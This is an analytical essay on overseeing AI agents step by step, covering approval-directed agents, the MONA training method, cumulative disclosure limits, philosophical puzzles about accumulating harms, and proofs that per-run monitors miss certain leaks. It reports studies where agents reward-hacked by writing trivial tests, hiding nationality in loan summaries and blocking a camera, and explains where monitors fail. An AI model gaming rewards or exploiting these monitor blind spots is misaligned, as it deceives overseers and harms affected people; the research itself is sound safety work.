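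His example has a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, a goal-directed player makes the moves most likely to win, whereas Arthur makes the moves Hugh would think are good after long reflection. The real Hugh seldom has to rate anything, because Arthur predicts the ratings. The imagined Hugh can therefore spend hours on each decision and use assistants and computers that would be too expensive to use every time.

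Christiano claims that if Hugh is coherent, individual steps that he rates highly will lead to overall behaviour that he would approve of. He makes this claim about the small decisions inside Arthur's own reasoning, but the inference from parts to whole is the same, and it depends almost entirely on Hugh being coherent. If Hugh rated each $900 order only on whether $900 is a reasonable price, his ratings would be no better than the $1,000 threshold. Steps he rates highly will add up to behaviour he would approve of only if, in rating each one, he considers what has already happened and what is likely to follow.

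Ratings also have to reflect the stakes. Suppose Arthur is about to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggests that Hugh should give a very bad rating to driving onto a bridge that collapses, and only a small penalty for needless caution. If Hugh rates the collapse −1,000, for instance, the expected rating of driving falls to about −9, and Arthur turns back.

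Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, so he is limited by whichever of them is less able. Christiano hoped to strengthen the overseer along with the agent, an approach that led to the disputed idea of amplification. His main worry was whether anyone could build a capable agent of this kind without giving it internal goals of its own. An agent with such goals might look for actions that Hugh would mistakenly rate highly.

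### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind later turned a similar idea into a training method, which they describe in *MONA*. It combines what they call myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval: training optimises one step at a time, while the overseer judges each step by looking further ahead. The method applies to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes so as to get more of it. MONA shapes an agent during training and doesn't check a deployed agent's actions, but its experiments address the same question of what a judgement of one step must contain for the steps to add up to trustworthy behaviour.

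The paper addresses reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In multi-step reward hacking, at least two steps are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for the high reward. An overseer who looks at any one of these steps alone may see nothing wrong.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action aᵢ taken in state sᵢ gets credit for everything that follows. Training favours the action that maximises

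r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

where r is the reward for a step, E is the expected value, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. MONA replaces all the later rewards with the overseer's approval A of the action itself:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The algorithm records the agent attempting the whole task, then scores each step separately by adding its immediate reward to the overseer's approval. It makes high-scoring steps more likely, treating each as a complete task, so a reward at step two never reinforces what the agent did at step one. The overseer may consider a step's likely future effects when judging it, but must not wait to observe them.

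Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets now, for example by misleading the person who approves its actions. The proof also covers only incentives, so it doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave. An agent could carry out the first half of a reward hack by chance because that half looks good by itself, or keep bad habits from earlier training.

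Another of their theorems shows that if the approval of an action equals the expected value of everything that would follow under the best possible conduct, an agent that takes the best-rated action at each step also behaves optimally overall. This is a mathematical version of Christiano's condition that Hugh be coherent. But "optimally" here means according to the reward the designers wrote down. If that reward is flawed, approval that predicts it perfectly will lead the agent to the reward hack through a series of highly rated steps.

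### Three tests against ordinary training

The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, each built so that a multi-step reward hack was available.

| Environment | What the agent should do | The reward hack |
|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write ten tests for a programming problem, then write code that passes them | Write tests so easy that wrong code passes |
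| Loan applications | Summarise an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the summary and use it to decide |
| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into a hole on a small grid, watched by a camera that ends the game | Block the camera with a box, then push both boxes in |

For the programming task, the agent was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, told by the researchers to be a bad programmer so that it had something to learn. A second model scored the agent's tests for correctness, and the agent earned reward when its code passed them. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the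 list. It earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of good tests that neither agent had seen.

In the loan task, the researchers generated data in which the correct answer was always "accept" for Welsh applicants and always "reject" for English ones, while the applicant's finances indicated the correct answer only 70% of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, although a monitor that read its summaries found almost no mention of nationality. The agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it claimed a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else, it warned that she had very little disposable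 income. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality did not change its decisions.

Each sentence in the summary is defensible, and so is a decision to reject someone whose summary is discouraging, but together they apply a criterion that the agent was not entitled to use. The researchers once accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them and got almost the same result, so the penalty does not explain the hiding. They suspect that the model's earlier training had already made it tend to avoid mentioning nationality.

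Camera Dropbox allowed longer sequences, of up to 50 moves. The MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. As the researchers let training look further ahead, the agent became more likely to block the camera. They also used MONA to train an agent that always cheated, and the agent unlearned the cheating, so MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the overseer based its approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent soon learned to influence the copy's decisions through the tone of its summaries, and nationality again affected the results. A better predictor can cause the same problem. Suppose the overseer used a prediction market to forecast how well each summary would score. Traders might spot the hidden nationality and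 correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it.

### How much depends on the overseer

Filan (2025) interviewed co-author David Lindner for a podcast and was sceptical about the programming result. Ten copies of a trivial test can all be correct, so if the first step earns reward only for correctness, nothing in one-step training favours thorough tests over trivial ones. Lindner answered that the model scoring the tests probably had some preference for varied ones, although its instructions mentioned only correctness, and that the team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He thought a human overseer would have the same vague sense that ten identical tests are odd. That is plausible, but it means that the judgement that thorough tests are better for the task as a whole came from the scoring model, not from MONA.

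Filan also raised an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo, that an overseer who approves a step by imagining the future can be wrong about that future. For example, an overseer may approve the first paragraph of an AI system's book because they imagine a bestseller, even though the book will turn out to be propaganda. MONA doesn't remove this danger. Lindner defends the method by arguing that an agent has fewer ways to deceive an overseer in one step than in ten, and that the first moves of a long deception tend to look strange. The experiments support this only in simple settings, since the two that used language models had just two steps each.

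The method can also make agents less capable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would have rated that move poorly, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In the three tests, MONA agents did better by the designers' own standard because the measured reward was flawed and the overseer's judgement was good enough to compensate. Where the measured reward is accurate, as in Go, ordinary training should produce better agents. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still notice and correct those systems' reward hacks.

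The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a perfect solution to the task, which no real overseer has. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with approval from simple classifiers trained on examples. In the data from the original experiments, agents with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while agents trained using MONA with perfect approval never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With learned approval, Heath's best agent never cheated either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. His training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, and he mostly ran each version once. As he points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. It mainly shows that nobody has yet built a learned overseer good enough to settle the question,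 even on a four-by-four grid.

### Open-ended tasks

Step-by-step checking works in these cases because somebody has already judged the actions as a whole and built that judgement into the check. The pharmacist knows the two drugs are lethal together. The budget check counts everything the agent has spent or promised, and MONA's overseer considers where a step is leading. Once that judgement exists, applying it to one action at a time takes little effort and can protect a run of any length.

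For a monthly budget, a person can make the judgement completely and in advance. If the company asks the agent to get a new office ready for forty people, the company can make only part of the judgement in advance. It can still write invariants for the budget, the list of approved suppliers and the number of people allowed on each floor. But whether to sign a five-year lease on the furniture depends on plans that may change, and some of the harms that matter, such as a slow loss of goodwill among suppliers, have no sharp limit to write as an invariant. For such decisions and harms, the company needs an overseer who can look ahead, and the overseer's foresight limits what the check can guarantee.

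An overseer who only blocks dangerous steps needs less foresight than one who trains an agent to be good at its job. AlphaGo's move baffled the experts, but nobody had to understand it to know it was safe, because a move in Go affects only the board. The difficult steps are those the overseer doesn't understand and that could do serious damage, such as an unfamiliar change to the software that runs a hospital. Blocking all such steps is safe only if not taking them is also safe, and it may prevent much of the agent's useful work.

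The overseer can also choose how much counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable damage in one, and no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. They add that nobody knows how small that would have to be for very capable agents. But a step can also be too small to reveal its purpose. A single keystroke in an email can't do much harm, but nobody can tell from it what the email will say. The overseer can easily judge the finished email before it goes out, provided that the agent needs approval to send it.

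## Small effects that accumulate

Each of the purchasing agent's six $900 orders added only a little to its spending, but together they broke the budget. This is the simplest way for composition to fail. It is also the easiest to prevent if somebody knows the limit, with an inductive invariant like the one for the budget.

The agent's dealings with suppliers are harder to police. Suppose it keeps asking one supplier for small favours, such as a rushed delivery, a few more days to pay or a free return. The supplier barely minds any single request. After enough of them it will drop the company as a customer, but nobody can predict which request will make it do so.

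### Counting what an agent discloses

An overseer can count disclosures of personal information much as it counts dollars. A user who lets an assistant share a few free slots with a colleague hasn't agreed to let it reveal the whole calendar one slot at a time. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents respect a limit on total disclosure. They gave two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4, a calendar task in which each disclosure passed its own check but the user had consented to only a limited amount overall. They ran the task 60 times with each model under each of three arrangements.

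| Extra guard | Runs in which Qwen3-30B disclosed too much | Runs in which Gemma-4 disclosed too much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Compares each action with the agent's declared purpose | 20 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Tracks the cumulative total | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The guard that checked each action's purpose made no measurable difference. The drop from 22 to 20 could easily be due to chance, although with so few runs the guard might have cut the failure rate by as much as 20 percentage points. Pandey and colleagues had expected little from it, because the purpose of any single action doesn't reveal the excess. Sharing a tenth free slot has the same purpose as sharing the first, which is to arrange a meeting.

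A guard that blocked everything would also have scored zero, so the control runs matter. The agent never disclosed too much, even without a guard, on a benign version of the task or on another version that the paper calls a clean-intent baseline. The cumulative guard didn't block any of the 60 runs on either version, though its true rate of wrongly blocking such runs could be as high as 4.9%.

The zero in the bottom row was almost guaranteed, because the guard measured the same quantity that defined a failure. Pandey and colleagues treat it only as a sign that the guard works as designed. The 22 failures are more informative, but they depend on the model. Gemma-4 had none, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed within a narrow sharing limit in all ten runs of a separate test, although that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The tasks were also artificial. The experiment therefore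 provides little evidence of how often agents in commercial use share too much, but it does show that a purpose check can miss oversharing.

An overseer also couldn't protect the user by listing the forbidden sequences, because their number grows too quickly with length. In the team's formal model of the task, which has eleven possible actions, only one sequence of three actions breaks the limit, but 29,337 sequences of seven actions do. A single running total catches them all. Of the six guardrail designs the team surveyed, only two, Fides and SAFEFLOW, have access to enough information to track cumulative consent. The team assessed the published designs and didn't run the software.

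When an agent exceeds the user's consent in this way, a specific disclosure takes the total past the limit. The requirement is therefore what computer scientists call a safety property, meaning that any violation can be found in a finite part of a single run. (The paper's main theorem concerns violations that can't be found in any single run.) But the count only establishes legitimacy, in that the agent kept to what the user had agreed to. Disclosures within the limit can still be harmful, since a stalker might learn where to wait from just a few slots.

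### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) is the standard philosophical example of a harm without a sharp limit. A man wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000, starting at 0, and he can't feel any difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he may turn the dial up one notch for $10,000, but he may never turn it back. Every week the money seems well worth taking. After 1,000 weeks, or about nineteen years, he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly give it all up to return to 0.

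The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. Under standard decision theory, preferences that run in a circle are irrational. But Portmore points out in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* that they are very common. A smoker may always prefer to quit after one more cigarette, and still prefer quitting now to never quitting. Portmore also describes an official deciding how many citizens to order to cut their carbon emissions. Whatever the number, she would rather order one fewer, but she would rather order everyone than no one.

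One reply is that the dial does have a sharp limit. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest letting the man try the settings many times in different orders and describe his pain each time. Since 0 and 1,000 feel very different, his descriptions must shift somewhere between them. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4% of the time. He should then conclude that the extra notch hurts slightly more on average. At some notch, the extra pain will outweigh the extra $10,000.

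If that is right, somebody could in principle measure where the man should stop, though telling 3.7% from 4% reliably would take tens of thousands of trials at each setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, also doubt that the answer lies in a hidden difference. The man may care only about how he feels now, not how often he would use some word for it. The puzzle also remains if he can barely feel each notch, because a large sum of money still seems worth a very slight pain.

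Their main counterexample is a smoker whose every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. No harm builds up from one cigarette to the next, so she faces the same choice each time. If she weighs each cigarette by itself and her preferences stay the same, she has to smoke all of them or none. But smoking a few and then quitting to protect her health seems sensible, even though no measurement could identify the cigarette at which smoking stopped being worth the risk.

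Tenenbaum and Raffman also imagine a self-torturer with amnesia. Each week he has forgotten the earlier weeks, thinks his pain comes from an accident, and has no reason to expect another offer. He ends up in the same agony, but nobody could fault any of his decisions given what he knew. Similarly, a per-action check that keeps no record can give the correct result for every action, given the information available, and still allow the whole series.

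### Vague projects

Tenenbaum and Raffman solve the puzzle with the idea of a vague project, one that isn't completed at any definite moment. In their main example, a woman is writing a book. On a Sunday afternoon she can always read one more newspaper article without endangering the book, but if she does so every time she would rather be reading, she will never finish the book.

If you pass seven shops that sell milk on your way home, you can buy it at any of them, but if you have walked past six, you have to stop at the seventh. A budget works the same way, because once the agent has spent $4,500, it must refuse the next $900 order. The book is different, because the writer has to work often enough, but there is no particular moment at which she has to work.

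On this view, a vague project requires a person to do enough over the whole period and gives them many permissions along the way. The writer may put the newspaper down at four o'clock even though one more article would be pleasant and harmless. The self-torturer has two vague projects, making enough money and living a life relatively free of pain. Together they require him to stop at a setting acceptable for both, and permit him to stop at any of many settings even though the next notch would earn him more money. If he goes all the way to 1,000, he has acted irrationally, but he need not have made a mistake at any one notch. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this top-down irrationality.

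Chappell expected every forbidden sequence of acts to contain at least one forbidden act. Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that every irrational sequence of choices must contain an irrational choice. They also think that whether someone should take a step can depend on the series it belongs to. Suppose Barry, who has mild back pain, can earn $100,000 by accepting a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. He should take the money. The self-torturer may refuse an equally good offer, because he knows many more like it will follow.

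Other philosophers doubt that vagueness causes the problem. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), a blog post, argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague, and that it would be strange for a writer to aim at some vague level of "good enough". If more pain is always somewhat worse, there may be an exact best place to stop, even if nobody can find it. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, suspects that the case is only a version of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. That paradox affects nearly every ordinary word and gives no special reason to revise the theory of rational choice. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the self-torturer has to decide at each notch whether the extra pain is worth the money, as well as look for the point where bearable pain ends.

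This dispute matters more for a theory of rationality than for oversight. An overseer can't identify the best stopping point by checking each step on its own, whether that point doesn't exist or merely can't be found.

### Is an arbitrary stopping line rational?

According to White (2017), the most common answer to Quinn's puzzle is that the self-torturer should adopt a reasonable plan for when to stop at the outset and stick to it. Suppose he plans to stop at 25. Michael Bratman argues that he should keep to this plan because he can expect to regret abandoning it. If he doesn't stop at 25, he has little reason to think he will stop anywhere else. Duncan MacIntosh proposes that the self-torturer pick his stopping point at random from a clearly safe range.

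Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what is wrong with going on to 26 and stopping there. The man has $10,000 more and feels no different. He also has good reason to expect to stop in time, since he knows the end of the dial is unacceptable. People do this all the time without a plan, as when someone takes a break from writing a memo to look at the internet and usually stops in time to finish it. White considers both this answer and the plan-based one incomplete.

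Tenenbaum and Raffman seem to be right that a person with good judgement can stop at 26 without any failure of rationality. A per-action check, however, has to allow or block each notch. If it allows all 1,000, the disaster happens. If it blocks any, the first one it blocks is in effect its line, whether or not anybody chose it. An instruction to stop "somewhere reasonable" gives the check no reason to block any particular notch, so the overseer does better to choose the line beforehand, while thinking about the whole dial. Having such a line is rational even though its exact position is arbitrary.

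If the line is at 25, the man stops with $250,000 and turns down another $10,000 to avoid a notch he wouldn't have felt. If he could have lived comfortably at 100, he has given up $750,000. But a line that is too high would hurt him far more, because he can never turn the dial back. That is a reason for the overseer to set the line low at first and raise it later if necessary. Raising it has to be a fresh decision about the whole dial, because the argument for one exception at 25 applies equally well at 26, and granting exceptions one notch at a time would soon remove the limit.

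A line also changes what the agent is entitled to do. Suppose the company allows the purchasing agent three favours per supplier each quarter. A fourth request might do no harm, but it would exceed the agent's mandate, and anybody can check that even though nobody can say exactly when the favours become unsafe. The self-torturer can revise his own plan at 25 because it is his money and his pain. The purchasing agent works for somebody else and can't revise the limit itself, so Tenenbaum and Raffman's objection doesn't justify exceeding it.

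### Satan's Apple

The self-torturer's dial has a last setting, but *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a case with no last step. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces, and Eve may take any pieces she likes. She must leave the Garden of Eden only if she takes infinitely many. She cares most about staying in the Garden, and after that about eating as much apple as possible.

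Satan advises Eve to consider the pieces one at a time. Whatever she does about the others, she is better off taking piece 1. If she takes only finitely many others, an extra piece won't get her expelled from the Garden. If she takes infinitely many others, she will be expelled anyway and might as well have the extra piece. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so Eve takes them all and is expelled.

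The flaw in Satan's argument is clearer if Eve has to choose all her pieces at once. In a finite wardrobe, if one pair of trousers looks better than the others whatever else you wear, the best outfit includes that pair. But Eve has no best choice, because adding one more piece improves any finite selection. She therefore shouldn't conclude that she should take every piece just because each one improves her selection. She should take some large finite number, even though taking more would always have been better.

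If she decides about the pieces one at a time but can commit irrevocably to taking the first million and no more, she is in the same position as if she had chosen them all at once. A plan she can revise doesn't help, because after a million pieces she will still be better off with one more. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she can't bind herself, and believes that taking a piece has no influence on what she does later, she is rationally required to take every piece. On their view, she loses the Garden because she can't bind herself, not because she reasons badly.

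To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite series of advisers who care only about her, each in a separate cubicle and responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37, and every other adviser should do the same with theirs. If a company sends each of an agent's actions to a different reviewer who sees none of the other actions, its reviewers are in the same position as the advisers, and choosing more careful or more loyal reviewers wouldn't help.

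Arntzenius and colleagues reject the idea of top-down irrationality. They argue that people only ever face particular decisions at particular times, so someone whose every choice is rational is beyond criticism. Their defence of standard decision theory relies on the principle that a decision rule isn't discredited if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) shows that this principle would have surprising consequences in other debates and suggests rejecting it. Even if Arntzenius and colleagues are right and Eve is blameless, she has still lost the Garden, and an overseer's job is to prevent that loss.

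No real agent takes infinitely many actions, but in many tasks it can always take one more. Suppose the purchasing agent is collecting quotes for desks. Another quote takes only a day and might save $50, so getting one more always looks worthwhile, but if the agent never orders, the staff never get desks. No single quote takes it past a limit, and however long it has waited, it can still order tomorrow. A deadline solves the problem by setting a last day to order.

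The overseer can bind the agent in a way that Eve can't bind herself, because the agent can't revise a deadline or cap built into the check. But the limit has to be firm. If Eve kept even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others, she would be certain to end up with infinitely many. Over a finite run, a small chance of breaking the limit does less damage, although the errors of a fallible check also add up.

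### Which totals an overseer can count

Spending is the easiest total to limit, because every order has a price and the company has already chosen the limit. The same goes for the number of emails an agent sends or the hours of computing it uses. With disclosures, somebody first has to decide what counts as one. A free slot on Thursday and the reason for a hospital appointment are both single calendar entries, but revealing them shouldn't count equally toward the limit the user has agreed to. Once the user and the overseer have settled how to count disclosures, a running total is enough to enforce the limit.

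Supplier goodwill has no natural unit or known limit, but the company can count a proxy, such as favours, and set a cap in advance. The count will be crude because it treats a free return of a $5 stapler like a month's delay in paying for forty desks, so the agent could stay within three favours a quarter and still lose the supplier. The company can improve the cap by periodically asking suppliers how the relationship is going, but it should make any change for the next quarter, not while the agent is asking for a fourth favour.

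## Violations that no single run shows

A running total can catch an assistant that shares too much of a calendar, because a particular disclosure takes the total past the limit. In other violations, no single action crosses a limit. If the purchasing agent places one order per run and always picks the same one of two equally good suppliers, the company may object, but it would find nothing wrong in any single run, however carefully it read.

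Computer scientists have studied requirements like this since the 1980s, largely to protect classified information. They worked out which requirements a monitor can enforce by watching one run at a time.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

The limits on spending and disclosure are safety properties, because every violation shows up in some finite part of a single run. The term is technical and need not involve harm. Once an order takes the total past $5,000, no later order can bring it back down. In symbols, P is a safety property if, for every run σ that violates P, there is a step i such that

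σ[..i]τ violates P for every continuation τ

where σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ.

A liveness property requires instead that something good eventually happens, such as the desks arriving. However late the desks are, they could still arrive tomorrow, so no finite record proves a violation. Leslie Lamport first described both kinds of property. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later proved that every requirement on single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property, as Clarkson and Schneider (2009) recount in *Hyperproperties*.

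Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a violation. Firewalls work this way, and so do most per-action checks on agents. Such a monitor has three limits:

1. It observes only this run, so its verdict can't depend on what happens in other runs.
2. It can't foresee the rest of the run. If the steps so far are unacceptable, it has to stop the program, even if later steps would have put things right, because the run might end there.
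3. If it rejects a run, it has to do so after a finite number of steps.

A monitor working within these limits can enforce only safety properties, and Schneider adds that it can't enforce all of them. For example, halting the purchasing agent doesn't stop a supplier from collecting money that the agent has already promised. A monitor that can also insert actions, such as cancelling a contract, can enforce some requirements that aren't safety properties.

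Within their limits, several of these monitors running at once enforce all of their policies. Blocking extra runs never breaks a safety property, so a monitor can also enforce a stricter policy in place of the intended one. However, the stricter policy stops some acceptable runs. For example, a ban on outside email after reading a confidential file keeps an agent from emailing a restaurant to book a table.

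### Requirements on sets of runs

Clarkson and Schneider called a requirement on a set of runs a hyperproperty. Let T be the set of all runs a system can produce. An ordinary requirement P is a set of acceptable runs, and the system meets it if every run in T is in P (T ⊆ P). A hyperproperty H is a collection of acceptable sets of runs, and the system meets it if T is one of those sets (T ∈ H).

One of their examples is a limit on the average response time over all runs. A request that takes three hours may be fine if most others take a minute, so judging the slow run requires knowing about the others. A company can approximate this requirement by treating a year of runs as one long run and keeping a running average. A tally of orders would also expose the purchasing agent's favouritism.

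A longer record helps much less with checking noninterference, the requirement that secret inputs make no difference to public outputs. In the version that Goguen and Meseguer proposed in 1982, deleting every command from users with access to secrets would not change what the other users see. To judge a run by this standard, an overseer has to know what the system would have shown if the secrets had been different, which depends on another possible run that may never take place.

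A monitor that blocks actions can also break noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the possible outputs don't depend on it. Restricting the system to always output the secret bit makes it leak, even though every remaining run was possible before. A per-action check can cause the same problem. Suppose an assistant offers colleagues free hours at random, and a check blocks any hour right after a confidential interview so that the user can rest. The check makes the hours on offer depend on when the interview is, which leaks information about it.

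### Secure parts that leak when joined

Assume-guarantee reasoning lets an overseer prove that an agent and a bookkeeping program together stay within budget. In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean (1994) points out that Abadi and Lamport's version of this reasoning covers only requirements on single runs, so it doesn't apply directly to confidentiality. McCullough (1988) had already found, in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, that systems that each meet a form of noninterference can fail to meet it when connected.

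A report that McCullough later co-wrote has a simpler example of the same failure. Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, call a system secure if someone who sees only its public outputs can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs. They describe two machines:

- Machine A receives secret messages and also sends some, whenever it likes. At some point it emits a public "stop" signal, followed by the word "odd" or "even" according to how many secret messages it has handled, counting both kinds.
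- Machine B works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal instead of emitting it.

Each machine is secure by itself. Someone who reads "odd" learns nothing about the messages A received, because A could always have sent one more or one fewer.

The two machines can be connected so that each receives the secret messages the other sends, and A's stop signal goes to B. Every message between them adds one to both counts. If no secret message arrives from outside, the counts are equal and the machines publish the same word. If a single secret message arrives from outside, one machine publishes "odd" and the other "even". Anyone who sees two different words therefore knows that at least one secret message came in from outside, although neither machine alone would have revealed this.

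McLean traced the failure in McCullough's original example to feedback, in which the second system's output returns to the first as input. If information flows only one way between the systems, the form of noninterference that McCullough studied still holds when they are combined. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, also proved that noninterference composes without feedback, and gave a way of connecting systems that preserves it even with feedback. In McLean's explanation, these security conditions require that for any two possible runs there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. Feedback makes many runs impossible, because the messages each system sends must match those the other receives, and the required third run is often one of them.

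McCullough also worked out how much an outsider could learn. In his example, each of two components shows the outsider a certain message half the time when it has no secret work in progress. If each component finishes its secret work quickly enough, the message still appears half the time, so neither component alone reveals anything. Once they pass work back and forth, a flood of secret requests keeps one of them always busy. The outsider then never sees both messages together, whereas with no secret requests both would appear 25% of the time.

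McCullough's remedy was a stricter condition called restrictiveness, from *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990). Roughly, a secret input may not change anything in the system's state that affects its later public behaviour. Machine B fails this test because one more secret message changes what it will publish after the stop signal. Any systems that pass can be joined, and the combined system also passes. The spending limit also had to be made stricter, since it became inductive only after the company also counted money the agent had promised.

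The problem extends beyond old military designs. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two systems can each meet the security condition that several practical programming tools enforce, yet violate it when they run side by side. An AI agent sends requests to its tools and acts on what comes back, so it normally operates with feedback. Testing the agent and each tool separately would not establish that they keep a secret when used together.

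### The scheduling assistant

Pandey and colleagues apply these ideas to an AI agent in an example that needs only one system. A user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share which hours she is free. The assistant may tell her colleagues that she is busy at a certain hour, but not why.

Suppose two versions of her week have the same free hours, but one busy slot is an ordinary meeting in the first version and a confidential interview in the second. The assistant offers her colleagues slot 10 in the first version and slot 11 in the second. She is free at the offered time in both versions. Each time, the assistant reads the calendar, works out the free hours and proposes one of them, and each action passes its check.

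A colleague who knows the assistant's habits can work out from an offer of slot 11 that the user has an interview. One message can therefore give the secret away, but it can't show that this has happened, because an assistant that offered slot 11 whether or not she had an interview would send the same message. The violation is first of all one of legitimacy, since the user never agreed to let the reason affect what her colleagues learn. Whether it is also unsafe depends on whether they could use the information to harm her, for example by getting her fired.

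The team states the requirement as a condition on pairs of runs. For a run t, low(t) stands for the declared purpose and other non-secret inputs, hi(t) for the sensitive context the assistant can read, and obs(t) for what it discloses. Two further functions come from the policy:

- D picks out the part of the context that the disclosure may depend on, which here is whether each slot is free.
- α picks out what matters in the disclosure, such as which slots the assistant offers, to whom, and with what reason attached.

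A set S of runs meets the purpose condition if, for any two runs t and t′ in S,

(low(t) = low(t′) ∧ D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′))) → α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

If two runs have the same non-secret inputs and the same authorised information, the agent must disclose the same thing in both. This is noninterference with an exception for whatever the user has agreed to share. The two versions of the week violate this requirement because the free hours are the same but the offers differ.

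### Why a monitor of single runs can't catch it

The main theorem is that a monitor that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violation of the purpose condition. The proof is short:

1. Take a set that contains only one run, t. The condition can compare t only with itself, and α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t)), so the set meets the condition. The same is true of every run.
2. A monitor that never raises a false alarm can't flag a run that meets the condition by itself.
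3. Every run does, so the monitor can't flag any run, and it detects nothing.

The proof makes no assumption about how the monitor reaches its verdicts, so it also applies to a more capable model that reads the run more carefully.

The difficulty doesn't come only from counting an alarm as false whenever the run looks fine by itself. Pandey and colleagues prove a related result about agents that choose partly at random. Suppose a monitor has a list of the free hours and a record of the assistant offering slot 11. A fair assistant picks among the free hours without regard to the reasons, while a leaky one usually offers slot 11 when there is an interview. Either could have produced this run, so the monitor cannot flag the leaky assistant on this evidence without also flagging the fair one.

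A single run can still give grounds for suspicion. If the assistant's written reasoning mentioned that the user would need a break after her interview, an overseer would be right to investigate. This is consistent with the theorem, because a monitor that acts on such clues will sometimes be wrong. For example, an assistant might mention the break and then offer the slot it would have offered anyway.

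Software that tracks secret data doesn't solve the problem either. It labels the reason for each appointment as confidential and checks whether any labelled value ends up in an outgoing message. Here the message contains only a free slot, which has no label. The software could also track every choice the reason might have influenced, but it would then have to block nearly everything the assistant disclosed after reading the full calendar. None of the six guardrail designs the team surveyed compares one run with another.

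### Nine judges and one audit

Pandey and colleagues tested the case on nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote ten scenarios that varied the slots, the hidden reason and the wording, and ran each one three times. In the per-action condition, each model judged every action separately and never saw the other run.

| What the judge saw | Scenarios in which it objected, out of 30 |
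|---|---|
| Two runs that leak the reason, one action at a time | 0 for eight judges, 3 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| Two runs that offer the same slot, one action at a time | 0 for seven judges, 1 for Kimi-K2.6, 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| An action that forwards data to an outsider on an injected instruction | 30 for all nine |
| The two leaking runs side by side | 30 for eight judges, 17 for Llama-4-Maverick |

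In the control runs, all nine judges blocked the obvious violation every time, which rules out the simplest explanation, that they approve everything. Kimi's three objections to the leaking runs probably reflect general caution, since it also objected once when there was no leak. Llama's 17 shows that a model can miss the difference even when it has both runs to compare.

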